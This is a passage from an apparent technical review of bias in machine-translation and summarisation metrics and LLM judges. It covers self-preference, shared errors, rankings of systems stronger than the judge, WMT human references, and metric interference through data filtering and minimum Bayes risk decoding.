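They suggest that training on a multilingual corpus may have made their model's translations different enough from those of most competitors for it to judge them fairly. To check, they computed the average cross-BLEU between each system and all the others. For most language pairs their model was an outlier, and the few systems that were even less like the rest were mainly online services or rule-based programs. Even the competitor closest to their model may therefore not have been very similar to it. The result is reassuring about a metric whose model is unlike the contestants, but it provides little evidence about one built on the same model as a contestant, as UvA-MT was in 2025.

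The test was also weak. It used only two systems per language pair, and a metric cannot rank a system too high if humans already rank it first. If the closest system is often among the best, the test would miss some of the metric's bias.

Deutsch and colleagues reply that the high correlations show a bias, and that Agrawal and colleagues only found no evidence that it harms the rankings. Both findings can be true, because a bias can change scores without changing their order. Suppose human raters give three systems 80, 74 and 60 points, and a metric gives the same scores except that it adds 4 points to the second system for resembling its own model. The scores become 80, 78 and 60, in the same order. A bonus of 8 points would put the second system first. A test based on ranks would miss the smaller bonus, which could still change the winner in a contest where the top systems are only two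 points apart.

The reply does not solve the problem of shared quality. In this example, the bias is the 4 points by which the metric's score exceeds the human one. Deutsch and colleagues correlated closeness with the whole score, most of which may be deserved. Agrawal and colleagues came closer to measuring the bias by comparing the metric's ranking with the human one, but their comparison was crude and covered few systems. A better test would check, across all systems, whether the difference between a system's metric score and its human rating (on a common scale) grows with closeness. The WMT data contain everything needed for this test.

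Measuring closeness by BLEU does not explain the disagreement either, because Deutsch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 for Prism-src when they also used BLEU.

### Comparing several metrics on the same summaries

Another way to separate favouritism from quality is to have different models score each other's outputs. If one model writes better summaries, all the metrics should give it high scores. But if each metric gives unusually high scores to its own model, quality cannot fully explain those scores.

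Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, did this with 20 metrics based on the language models BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, FLAN-T5 and Cohere. All of them use the probability of the summary, as Prism-src does for translations. The models summarised 500 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 500 from XSum, a news collection with one-sentence summaries. Each metric scored every model's summaries, and the researchers then rescaled each metric's scores so that its lowest-rated model got 0 and its highest-rated got 1.

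The scores were generally higher when the metric and the summariser used the same model, and this pattern was stronger without references than with them. It also extended to related models. T5 models of various sizes, with and without extra training on summaries, did better under T5-based metrics than under the others, and BART models showed a similar pattern with BART-based metrics.

Length explains part of this preference. Most metrics based on BART and GPT models gave longer summaries higher scores, and some BART models produced the longest ones. Metrics trained on XSum gave higher scores to short summaries. A metric that gives long texts higher scores will favour a model that produces them, even if the two have nothing else in common.

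Experts gave BART and T5 summaries of 100 SummEval articles almost the same average rating, 4.57 and 4.52 out of 5. T5-based metrics nevertheless scored the T5 summaries higher than other metrics did, and metrics based on BART and GPT models favoured the BART summaries in the same way. Only some of the T5-based metrics ranked T5 first, and Liu and colleagues consider the human data too limited for a firm conclusion. Still, because the two sets of summaries were about equally good, this comparison comes closer to isolating a preference than the pseudo-reference correlations do.

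### Why separate models write alike

Two models can resemble each other without sharing any code. Training adjusts a translation model until it gives high probability to the translations in its training data, so two models trained on the same data approximate the same distribution. If S and M are both close to that distribution, they are usually close to each other, which makes D(S‖M) small and the score high.

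Beam search can make two models' outputs even more alike than their probabilities. Suppose the training data translate *Kater* as "cat" 60% of the time and as "hangover" 40% of the time, and that neither model makes good use of the context. One model learns a probability of 0.62 for "cat" and the other 0.58. If both sampled from these probabilities, they would agree about 52% of the time. If both always choose the more probable word, they always agree, and both are wrong when *Kater* means "hangover". A metric built on one of these models would then give the other's mistake a fairly high score.

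Deutsch and colleagues suspect that something like this happens with Prism-src and QuestEval. Prism-src's model was trained on standard translation data, and the component that weights QuestEval's questions was trained on CNN/DailyMail, as were the summarisers being tested. They expect COMET-QE to be less affected because it was trained on human ratings. They did not test this explanation by changing the training data.

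Prism's training corpus consists mainly of sentence pairs from Wikipedia, the European Parliament, the United Nations and news sites. For most languages it differs considerably from the data that WMT supplied to competitors, but for Kazakh it includes the WMT data. Agrawal and colleagues note in a footnote that their model's translations were closer to the competitors' for Kazakh than for other languages. They do not report whether the metric ranked systems less fairly for Kazakh.

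Liu and colleagues found that sharing training data could matter more than sharing a base model. T5-based metrics trained on XSum scored summaries from XSum-trained BART models higher than those from T5 models without that training, even on CNN/DailyMail articles. This is probably largely because both the metrics and the BART models had learned from XSum to favour one-sentence summaries.

With large language models, the overlap is harder to avoid because developers all train them on much of the public internet. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models. On the HELM benchmark data, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, which is about twice the rate the baselines predicted, or more. Two related Llama models from Meta did so 97% of the time. Models from the same company or with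 the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often than others, and so did more accurate models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that LLM judges favour models similar to themselves. This bias could grow as models become more alike, and the study found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity removed the agreement that comes from accurate models being right more often. Harder questions did not explain the trend either.

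*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and gives overlapping training data as one likely cause. Those figures probably overstate how similar the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered "50%" would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

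The three studies suggest that choosing a judge from a different company removes only part of the similarity between the judge and the model it evaluates. The similarity may be greater still when developers train one model on another's outputs.

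## Why a better system can lose marks, and when it does not

Under a reference-free metric, a system gains marks by writing what the metric's model would have written and loses marks for any departure from it, whether a correction or a new mistake. If the model would translate *Kater* as "cat", a system that corrects this to "hangover" scores lower, as the human translator did under Prism-src. This is what Deutsch and colleagues mean when they say that a metric can penalise improvement.

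A better system can lose some marks and still score higher overall, because it usually also gains marks by avoiding mistakes that the metric detects. The gains and losses are easiest to compare for questions with a single right answer.

### Scoring by the judge's own answers

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge model can rank systems in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. In their setting, the judge answers a set of yes/no questions, and every other system's score is the share of its answers that match the judge's. If each tested system is right wherever the judge is right, and sometimes elsewhere too, the more accurate of any two systems gets the lower score (Proposition 1).

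Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and a system's score is the number of its answers that match the judge's. System A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and system B gets those 80 right and 15 more. Both agree with the judge on the 80. On the other 20, a system agrees with the judge exactly when the system is also wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. A is wrong on 15 of these and B on 5, so A scores 95 and B scores 85. The judge's own answers would score 100, and a system that answered everything correctly would score 80. If a system gets right everything the judge does, its score as a fraction is a + (1 − b), where a is the judge's accuracy and b is the system's, so the score falls as b rises.

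Dorner and colleagues defend their assumption by citing earlier findings that when one real classifier beats another, it is for the most part right wherever the weaker one is. Few systems improve on another without breaking anything, however. To allow for that, count a system's corrections (questions where the judge is wrong and the system right) and its new errors (questions where the judge is right and the system wrong). In the example,

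accuracy = 80 + corrections − new errors

score = 100 − corrections − new errors

The score correctly falls with each new error, but it also falls with each correction, when it should rise. A system that corrects nothing and adds 10 new errors scores 90 and ranks above B, even though it is right on 70 questions and B is right on 95.

The judge ranks two systems correctly if they differ mainly in their new errors. This is usually the case when both are much weaker than the judge, because they could make corrections on only 20 questions. A system stronger than the judge must make more corrections than new errors, so strong systems are more likely to differ in their corrections, which the score wrongly penalises.

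### Changing one assumption at a time

The result assumes that there is only one wrong answer and that the better systems keep all of the judge's right answers. The table shows how the scores change if either assumption is changed.

| System | True accuracy | Yes/no, right wherever the judge is | Open answers, wrong ones never coincide | Yes/no, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
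| A | 85 | 95 | 80 | 71 |
| B | 95 | 85 | 80 | 77 |

Suppose the questions have open answers, such as a name or a number, and no two systems ever give the same wrong answer. A and B now agree with the judge only on the 80 questions it got right, so they tie. B's ten extra right answers neither raise nor lower its score.

Real models do repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose that when a system and the judge are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer in a share c of cases. The system's score is then 80 plus c times the number of questions it got wrong. For multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, chance alone makes c one third, which gives A 85 and B about 82. With the 60% that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports for pairs of models on the HELM data, A gets 89 and B 83. So as long as both systems are right wherever the judge is, even matches by chance are enough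 to reverse their order.

Metrics give partial credit, so two translations that both wrongly say "cat" still get credit for matching on that word. Translations therefore don't belong with the open answers, even though they rarely match word for word.

**Independent errors.** Now return to yes/no questions, and suppose that whether a system is right has nothing to do with whether the judge is. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

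ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)b

This rises with b whenever a is above one half. Given enough questions, a judge that does better than a coin toss will therefore rank all the other systems correctly, though it will still rank itself first, with a score of 100.

When errors are independent, B corrects 19 of the judge's 20 mistakes and gets wrong 4 of the 80 items the judge gets right. A corrects 17 and gets 12 wrong. Compared with A, B loses two marks for its two extra corrections but gains eight by making eight fewer new errors, so it scores six marks higher.

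An inaccurate judge can still rank systems correctly. With a judge that is 60% accurate, A would score 57 and B 59. The order is right, but the gap is two points instead of ten, so a test would need many more questions to separate them. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gives the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. It preserved the ranking of the models almost perfectly. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports a similar check on a safety benchmark. Across 1,000 simulations that flipped the judge's labels at random, the model rankings stayed close to the original, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that this check does not rule out systematic bias.

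### Low marks in the right order

In the last column of the table, B is 95% accurate but scores only 77, which is still higher than A's score. A metric can therefore underrate every strong system yet rank them all correctly.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a more general formula that covers judges which only mark answers as correct or incorrect. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. A system with true accuracy θ has an expected score of

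(q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

When both rates equal a, this is the formula for independent errors. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. A system that is right 60% of the time scores 66%, one right 75% of the time scores 75%, and one right 95% of the time scores 87%. Weak systems score too high because the judge accepts some of their many wrong answers, and strong systems score too low because it rejects some of their many right ones. The systems still rank in the correct order because the score rises in a straight line with true accuracy.

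*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found a similar flattening in real data. On HELM, the researchers used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and scored other models by how often they agreed with it. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself and tended to underrate more accurate ones. Some judges also overrated models from their own company by a large margin. The researchers attribute the overrating to shared mistakes, since a judge counts a wrong answer as correct when it gave the same one. Independent errors would usually lower the score. On yes/no questions, for example, a judge that is 80% accurate would give a 70% accurate system a score of only 62%. An even flattening can leave the order of the systems intact, but the extra marks for models from the judge's own company can change it because they differ between models.

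The straight line holds only if q₀ and q₁ are the same for every system. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so a rate estimated on one agent may not hold for another. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports 90% confidence intervals computed from judges' uncorrected verdicts. The intervals nearly always contained the true value when GPT-5.2 judged Gemini 2.5 Pro, but never when it judged Qwen3-235B.

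### Real models on MMLU, and the worst case

Dorner and colleagues also tested rankings with judges whose errors were not random. In one demonstration, they used answers from GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on MMLU, as the answer key for scoring Claude Sonnet and several imaginary models. They made the imaginary models by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers, so each was strictly better than Claude. Scoring against GPT-4's answers badly distorted the models' order.

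Proposition 1 does not strictly apply here, because MMLU questions have several options and the improved models were not necessarily right wherever GPT-4 was. Correcting one of Claude's mistakes raises the score if GPT-4 answered that question correctly, lowers it if GPT-4 made the same mistake, and leaves it unchanged if GPT-4 made a different one. The distortion therefore indicates how many mistakes the two models shared.

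The other demonstration used real models from several companies, the ten best on HELM's MMLU ranking in July 2024. The judge, Llama-3 70B, supplied the answers for scoring them, and 79% of its answers were correct. The resulting order was not fully reversed this time, but it was still far from the true one.

Their Proposition 2 gives the worst case for any judge that returns a verdict of right or wrong. Let r be the share of a system's answers on which the judge's verdict is correct. In the worst case, the wrong verdicts all err in the same direction, so the system's score is too high or too low by 1 − r. If one system's score is too high by that much and another's is too low by the same amount, the difference between them is off by 2(1 − r). Without further assumptions, only systems whose true scores differ by more than this are safe to rank.

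Dorner and colleagues mention that the judges used with MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, agreed with experts 85% of the time. Errors at that rate can move each system's score by up to 15 points, so the better system is certain to score higher only if its true lead is more than 30 points. For example, a system with a true score of 80 could get 65, and one with a true score of 55 could get 70. Leading models are often two points apart. To guarantee the right order at that distance, the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time on both systems.

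The bound is pessimistic because it treats every error as favouring the same system. Results in practice are usually much better, but they vary a lot between judges. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on nine systems, which form 36 pairs. Agreement on individual verdicts was poor, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.217 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Even so, two judges reached a Kendall's tau of 0.889, each getting only two of the 36 pairs wrong. Two more each got six wrong, and the last got fifteen wrong, which is close to guessing.

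Poor verdicts can produce a good ranking, as the formula for independent errors predicts. The researchers simulated judges with the same agreement rates but randomly placed errors, and all five real rankings fell within the range of the simulated ones. This does not establish that the real errors were independent, because nine systems are too few to tell from a ranking whether the errors behind it were random or shared.

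*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives direct evidence that different judges share errors. It found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a judge of another kind. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the instructions or something else. Shared errors make it risky to treat agreement among judges as confirmation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that judges mostly agreed on the coarse order of models on two chatbot benchmarks and disagreed mainly in the middle of the ranking. People most need a judge there, since few need one to tell the best model from the worst.

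A judge's agreement rate also depends on the material. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 each matched the human preference about 85% of the time on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, Gemini and Claude reached 96% and DeepSeek reached 79%. A good result on familiar or easy comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do well on harder ones.

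### A middling translator that ranked well

The best counter-evidence comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who used their enlarged version of Prism to translate the WMT 2019 test sentences for several language pairs and compared its BLEU scores with those of the competing systems. For most of these pairs, Prism ranked near the median, so about half the competitors were better than the model that was scoring them.

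They then took all 885 pairs of systems that human ratings clearly separated and checked whether each metric also showed a statistically significant difference, and in which direction.

| Metric | Right order | Wrong order | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged Prism, no reference | 778 | 61 | 46 |
| BLEU, with a reference | 768 | 37 | 80 |

Prism, which sees no human translation, ranked 88% of the pairs correctly, and BLEU ranked 87%. Prism could hardly have done so well if every improvement on its model's own translations had lowered a system's score, because many of the systems were better than the model.

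Prism also ranked more pairs in the wrong order than BLEU, 61 against 37, because it found a significant difference more often. Most of the gap comes from translation into English, where Prism reversed 23 pairs and BLEU reversed 8. A developer who acts on every significant difference would make more wrong choices with Prism, but BLEU would leave more cases undecided.

The 88% also covers all pairs, and most pairs include at least one system that is no better than the metric's model. With twelve competitors, the average in this data, and a model at the median, six competitors are better than the model, and they form 15 of the 66 pairs. A metric could rank the other 51 pairs perfectly, guess at random on those 15, and still get about 89% right. There is no sign that Prism did this, and human ratings probably separate fewer of the pairs of two strong systems. But the overall figure cannot show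 how well Prism ranked the systems better than its own model, and Agrawal and colleagues do not report those pairs separately.

The model's place at the median is also uncertain, because it is based on BLEU. No human rated the model's own translations, and Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote that they therefore cannot describe the link between translation quality and metric quality more precisely.

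Agrawal and colleagues report that better translation models made better metrics. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.808 for a model with 473 million parameters to 0.858 for one with 900 million and 0.883 for the enlarged one with 1.8 billion. For English to German, a model of the kind that wins competitions reached 0.913, compared with 0.730 for the standard multilingual model and 0.806 for BLEU. They conclude that the quality of the evaluating model is the main factor in success, but that it does not have to be better than the systems it evaluates.

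This is compatible with Proposition 1 because the judge in that proposition has one answer per question and gives no credit for anything else, whereas Prism assigns a probability to every translation, including those it would never output. Suppose it gives its own faulty translation a probability of 0.6, a good one 0.3 and a terrible one 0.1. Its top translation is wrong, but it still ranks a system that writes the good translation above one that writes the terrible one. It gets the order wrong only if one competitor makes Prism's own mistake and another avoids it. Such cases may have been fairly rare in 2019, since Prism's translations were unlike those of most competitors.

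### Checking can be easier than producing

A judge might also recognise a good answer that it could not have produced. For example, someone who cannot factor a large number can still check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors. If judging is like this, the judge's own answer is not the standard, and a system can be far better than the judge without losing marks. Dorner and colleagues accept this exception, and their limit on how many human labels a judge can save applies only where judging is about as hard as the task.

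*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search. Anything that can check answers can also produce them by testing candidates one by one, but the search may take far too long. But in fields without an exact test, such as translation and summarisation, the check only estimates quality, so picking the highest-scoring candidate improves the result on average but is not guaranteed to improve it in any given case.

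Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, directly measured the gap between checking and answering for plain facts. They invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. At each stage they tested whether the models could supply the answer and, separately, whether they could tell if a proposed answer was correct. All the models learned to check before they learned to answer. The gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to answer collapsed much faster than the ability to check.

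They found the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 with real facts. The models could often confirm share prices and basketball scores that they could not recall, depending on how widely the internet covered those facts. For winning lottery numbers, which few pages repeat, the gap between confirming and recalling never fully closed.

So a model can mark an answer correct that it would not have given. But when Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one. A judge that accepts both would give an up-to-date system and an outdated one the same mark. The better system would lose no marks but get no credit for its improvement, as in the example with open answers.

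How easily a model can check an answer also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can dismiss "Banana" as the French capital far more easily than "London". As systems improve, more of their remaining mistakes will be plausible ones like "London".

### Judges and stronger models

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found this in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They had 15 models solve problems with known answers and then judge one another's solutions without seeing those answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Weak models contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

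In Lee and colleagues' notation, q₀ fell from 0.68 to 0.17. Suppose the judge accepted 90% of correct solutions from either model and each model solved 60% of the problems. The Llama model would score 67 and the Qwen model 87, a 20-point gap between equally accurate systems. This error helps the stronger writer, the opposite of what happens in Proposition 1. A judge that misses sophisticated mistakes will often rank a better system first, but may give it too large a lead.

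Judging correct solutions was a smaller problem. Judges accepted most of them, and accepted more when a strong model had written them. They rejected more on harder problems, partly because a judge often worked out its own solution first and got it wrong. When that happens, a system loses marks for solving a problem that the judge could not, and the argument of Deutsch and colleagues fully applies.

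Across all problems, models that solved more also judged solutions more accurately, and the relationship was nearly linear. On hard maths problems, though, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65% however capable the judge was, where chance is 50%. For strong models' solutions, filtering with GPT-4o helped little more than filtering with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Checking may be easier than solving in general, but the advantage was smallest for hard problems and strong systems, where a better judge would be most useful.

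Judges trained specifically for evaluation have a further problem, because their training examples come from models that soon go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on older models' answers to olympiad-style maths problems and tested them on newer models' answers. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. Accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on the newer models' answers in all nine combinations of judge and training method. Training on the newer models' answers instead raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

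Part of this loss probably comes simply from the change of models. Judges trained on the newer answers also did worse on the older ones in eight of the nine cases, by 1.3 to 3.4 points, though the older answers should have been easier to judge. The experiment shows that an accuracy figure measured when a judge was new will probably be too high for later models. But both answers in each pair came from the same model, so we can't tell from these results whether the judges would rank a newer model below an older one.

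*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a statistical argument to reach the related conclusion that more capable models need more capable judges. For example, if a system fails on 2% of its answers and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones, most of the reported failures are the judge's mistakes.

### What "cannot reliably" means

A metric often cannot reliably rank systems that are better than its own model. It may still rank them correctly, as Prism probably did for many such systems in 2019, but nothing in the way the metric works guarantees the right order. A high rate of agreement with humans does not guarantee it either, unless the gap between the systems is very large.

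The metric is likely to misrank a better system that corrects mistakes the metric shares with some of the competitors. If every competitor translates *Kater* as "cat", they all gain the same undeserved marks and their order does not change. The order can change once one of them gets it right, and the more such mistakes that system corrects, the more marks it loses. It may still come first if it also makes far fewer ordinary mistakes than its rivals.

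When a new system scores below an old one, it may have added errors or removed some that the old system shared with the metric. The score alone does not show which. Finding out requires checking the outputs on which the new system and the metric disagree, using labels that do not come from the metric.

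## Translation: human text, tuned systems and official rankings

Professional translators write without help from a metric's model, so their translations are a direct test of whether the metric penalises better text. The test works only when the human translation is better, which is not always the case.

### Where two metrics placed human translations

Deutsch and colleagues scored the human references from WMT 2019 as if they were another system. Under Prism-src, many machine systems scored above the references in every language pair, and only one scored below them for German to English. Under COMET-QE, ordinary systems outscored the references less often, but translations that the researchers reranked with COMET-QE itself scored far higher.

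Prism-src can underrate human translations even though its model learned from human translators' work. A model trained on many translators spreads its probability over all the wordings they might have chosen. Beam search picks one of the most probable wordings, whereas a translator picks whatever suits the passage, and each unusual choice lowers the translation's average log-probability. Deutsch and colleagues also suspect that human text often lacks the patterns that Prism-src's model shares with other translation models.

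COMET-QE's bias may be milder because it was trained on people's ratings of both human and machine translations. But a metric trained on ratings can also learn the raters' mistakes. At WMT 2019, the raters were crowd workers and translation researchers, and crowd workers tend to accept subtle errors that professional translators would mark.

### Were the references any good?

A metric that ranks a human translation below a machine translation may be right. WMT 2019 had two human translations from German to English, one of which served as the reference. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) had two professional translators and one non-translator compare both with the output of the top system, Facebook's, on 317 sentences. The table gives the share of sentences for which each rater preferred the first or the second version;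 the rest were ties.

| Comparison | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | Non-translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference / Facebook | 39% / 40% | 42% / 46% | 22% / 59% |
| Other human / Facebook | 46% / 34% | 57% / 35% | 19% / 66% |
| Other human / reference | 49% / 35% | 56% / 37% | 30% / 40% |

Both translators thought the reference was the weaker of the two human versions and about as good as Facebook's. That explains why Facebook's system might outscore it. It does not explain Prism-src's ranking, because a translation level with the best system should come near the top and Prism-src put it next to last. (Toral's test was small, so "level" is approximate.)

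The better human translation was also less similar to Facebook's output, which had a BLEU score of 35.9 against the reference but only 26.5 against the better translation. A metric that rewards resemblance to machine output would probably have scored the better translation even lower.

Human raters now judge reference translations worse than machine translations more often. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) found that raters marked fewer errors in plain Gemini 1.0 Pro output than in the references for all six language pairs tested. At WMT, raters put the human translation in the winning group for eight of eleven language pairs in 2024 and six of fifteen in 2025. The two years covered different languages and the 2025 texts were harder, so the drop is not clear evidence of a trend. Still, a metric that scored the best machine translation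 above the human one would often have been right in 2025.

### LLM judges and professional translations

WMT's organisers now use LLM judges to check the references that they buy from translation agencies. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) used a GPT-4 judge that gives 0 to a perfect translation and deducts a point for each minor error. The Hindi reference got the worst average score, -3.33. The agency insisted that its translation was flawless, but human raters later put it in the third group, behind six machine systems. Human raters also put the Ukrainian reference in the third group, although the judge had given it -1.78, one of the better scores.

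Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, averaged the scores of two judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither judge saw a second human translation for comparison. Some of the results are below, where group 1 is the winning group.

| Human translation | Average judge score | Group by human rating |
|---|---|---|
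| English–Ukrainian | 84.0 | 2 |
| English–Korean | 83.6 | 1 |
| English–Czech | 79.7 | 3 |
| English–Serbian | 78.9 | 4 |
| English–Arabic | 73.0 | 1 |
| English–Icelandic | 72.9 | 1 |
| English–Russian | 69.7 | 3 |

Across all thirteen pairs with judge scores, the six human translations in a winning group averaged 78.0 and the other seven averaged 77.4. The judges' scores therefore said almost nothing about whether the translator had beaten the machines. (The groups also depend on how good the machines were in each language, so nobody should expect a close match.)

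The most striking case was Icelandic, where human raters placed the human translation alone in the first group, 20 points above the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Command A scored that translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, and the organisers think it may have underrated the text. Cohere had not optimised Command A for Icelandic, Estonian or Serbian, and the model also scored the Estonian and Serbian human translations 12 and 8 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. This fits the argument that a model is a poor judge of work beyond its own ability. Japanese fits less well, because Command A supports the language yet still scored the human translation 9 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Human raters again placed that translation alone in the first group.

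In the eleven pairs with fiction, the two judges scored human translations of stories higher than those of news, with averages of 80.0 and 74.4. However, the organisers had picked the hardest news articles and had too few stories to do the same for fiction. The averages also cover only human translations, so they don't show whether the judges would have preferred a machine's version of a story. Human ratings of fiction are an imperfect standard too. Kocmi and colleagues point out that annotators who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice.

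Good translations of speech can also lose marks because of errors in the source transcript. For the Czech videos, translators worked from a transcript that people had corrected, while the competing systems got the video and an automatic transcript with errors. If a judge uses the faulty transcript as its source, a correct translation of what the speaker said looks wrong. The Czech speech translations got the lowest judge scores of any text type into both German and Ukrainian, though difficult speech could also explain this.

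### When the system moves towards the metric

So far, the text was independent of the metric. Developers also use metrics to build their systems, and then the two are no longer independent. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this *metric interference*: developers tune a system with a metric and then evaluate it with the same metric or a related one. Normally a metric computes M(x, h(x), r), where h(x) is the system's output for the source x and r is the reference, if there is one. Under interference, it computes

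M(x, h(x; M′), r)

where M′ is the metric that influenced the system. M′ can be M itself or a metric with similar habits.

Interference comes from tuning a system toward a metric, whereas self-preference comes from a resemblance that exists before any tuning, as when the University of Amsterdam entered one model both as a translator and as a metric. A system that has nothing in common with COMET's model can still come to suit COMET if its developers keep the outputs or training examples that COMET scores highly. Changing to a judge built on a different model removes self-preference, but it removes interference only if the new judge does not share the old one's errors.

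Choosing the candidate translation with the highest metric score also favours errors that raise the score. Suppose a system generates 20 candidates for each sentence, and a metric's score for each is its true quality plus an error. Suppose also that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring candidate will then score 2.6 points above the mean on average, with 1.3 points coming from quality and 1.3 from error.

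A second metric with unrelated errors would show the true gain of 1.3. If its errors correlated at 0.5 with the first metric's, it would show about 2.0, even though nobody used it for selection.

When the candidates are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of only 0.3, selection still raises the first metric's score by almost 2 points but raises quality by less than 0.2. So as a translation model improves, more of the measured gain from selection may be illusory.

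### Filtering training data

Pombal and colleagues call interference *indirect* when the metric changes the system's training and *direct* when it chooses among finished outputs. Data filtering is a common indirect case. A developer starts with a large pool of sentence pairs, many of them taken from the web and badly aligned or translated. A reference-free metric scores every pair, and the developer trains the model only on the highest-scoring ones.

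Pombal and colleagues drew four training sets of 80,000 pairs each from 10 million translation pairs. They picked one set at random and filled each of the others with the top pairs according to one metric: CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. The three filtered sets overlapped very little. The researchers trained the same small Gemma model on each set and tested each version on the WMT 2023 texts.

From English to Chinese, the CometKiwi filter raised the CometKiwi score from 67.8 to 73.0 and chrF, which was not used for filtering, from 24.4 to 26.6. Scores on most other metrics also improved with every filter, so filtering seems to have produced better translation models. But each of the three filtering metrics gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection, so it is hard to say which filter was best.

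In 2025, WMT's organisers made this kind of filtering easy by supplying CometKiwi scores for the recommended training data. They also used a larger version of CometKiwi as one of the five metrics in their automatic ranking.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding, step by step

The most common form of direct interference is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which has four steps.

1. The translation model generates a set C of candidates by random sampling.
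2. The program takes one candidate y and scores it with the metric M, using another candidate y′ as a stand-in for the human reference.
3. It repeats this for every y′ and averages the results.
4. It does the same for every candidate and returns the one with the highest average.

As a formula, the output is

argmax over y in C of (1/|C|) Σ M(y, y′)

where the sum runs over all y′ in C. "Risk" here means expected loss, so a high average similarity is a low risk. Some metrics also read the source at each comparison.

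Suppose a model produces three translations of the *Kater* sentence. Two say "cat" in different words, and the third says "hangover". The metric gives a score of 0.8 between the two "cat" versions and 0.3 between either of them and the "hangover" version. Each "cat" version then averages 0.55 against the other two candidates, while the "hangover" version averages 0.3, so a "cat" version is selected. The method protects against outliers, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the samples share.

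With 20 candidates there are 400 comparisons per sentence, and with 128 there are 16,384. Reranking with a reference-free metric takes much less computation, because it scores each candidate once against the source.

### What COMET decoding did to the scores

Pombal and colleagues tested this with Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised for translation, using 20 candidates per sentence. All four worked at Unbabel, the company behind Tower. Their baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. They got these scores from English to Chinese, where higher is better. All the metrics except CometKiwi and xCOMET-QE used the human references.

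| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET-QE | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 84.31 | 43.23 |
| Bayes risk with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 85.58 | 39.75 |
| Bayes risk with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 85.41 | 38.91 |
| Bayes risk with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 84.14 | 43.45 |

Decoding with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. By a published rule of thumb, people would normally prefer a system with a gain that large more than 90% of the time. CometKiwi and xCOMET-QE scores also rose, although neither metric was used to choose translations, while chrF fell by 3.48 points. The effects were strongest for English to Chinese, the only one of four language pairs in which COMET and BLEURT disagreed.

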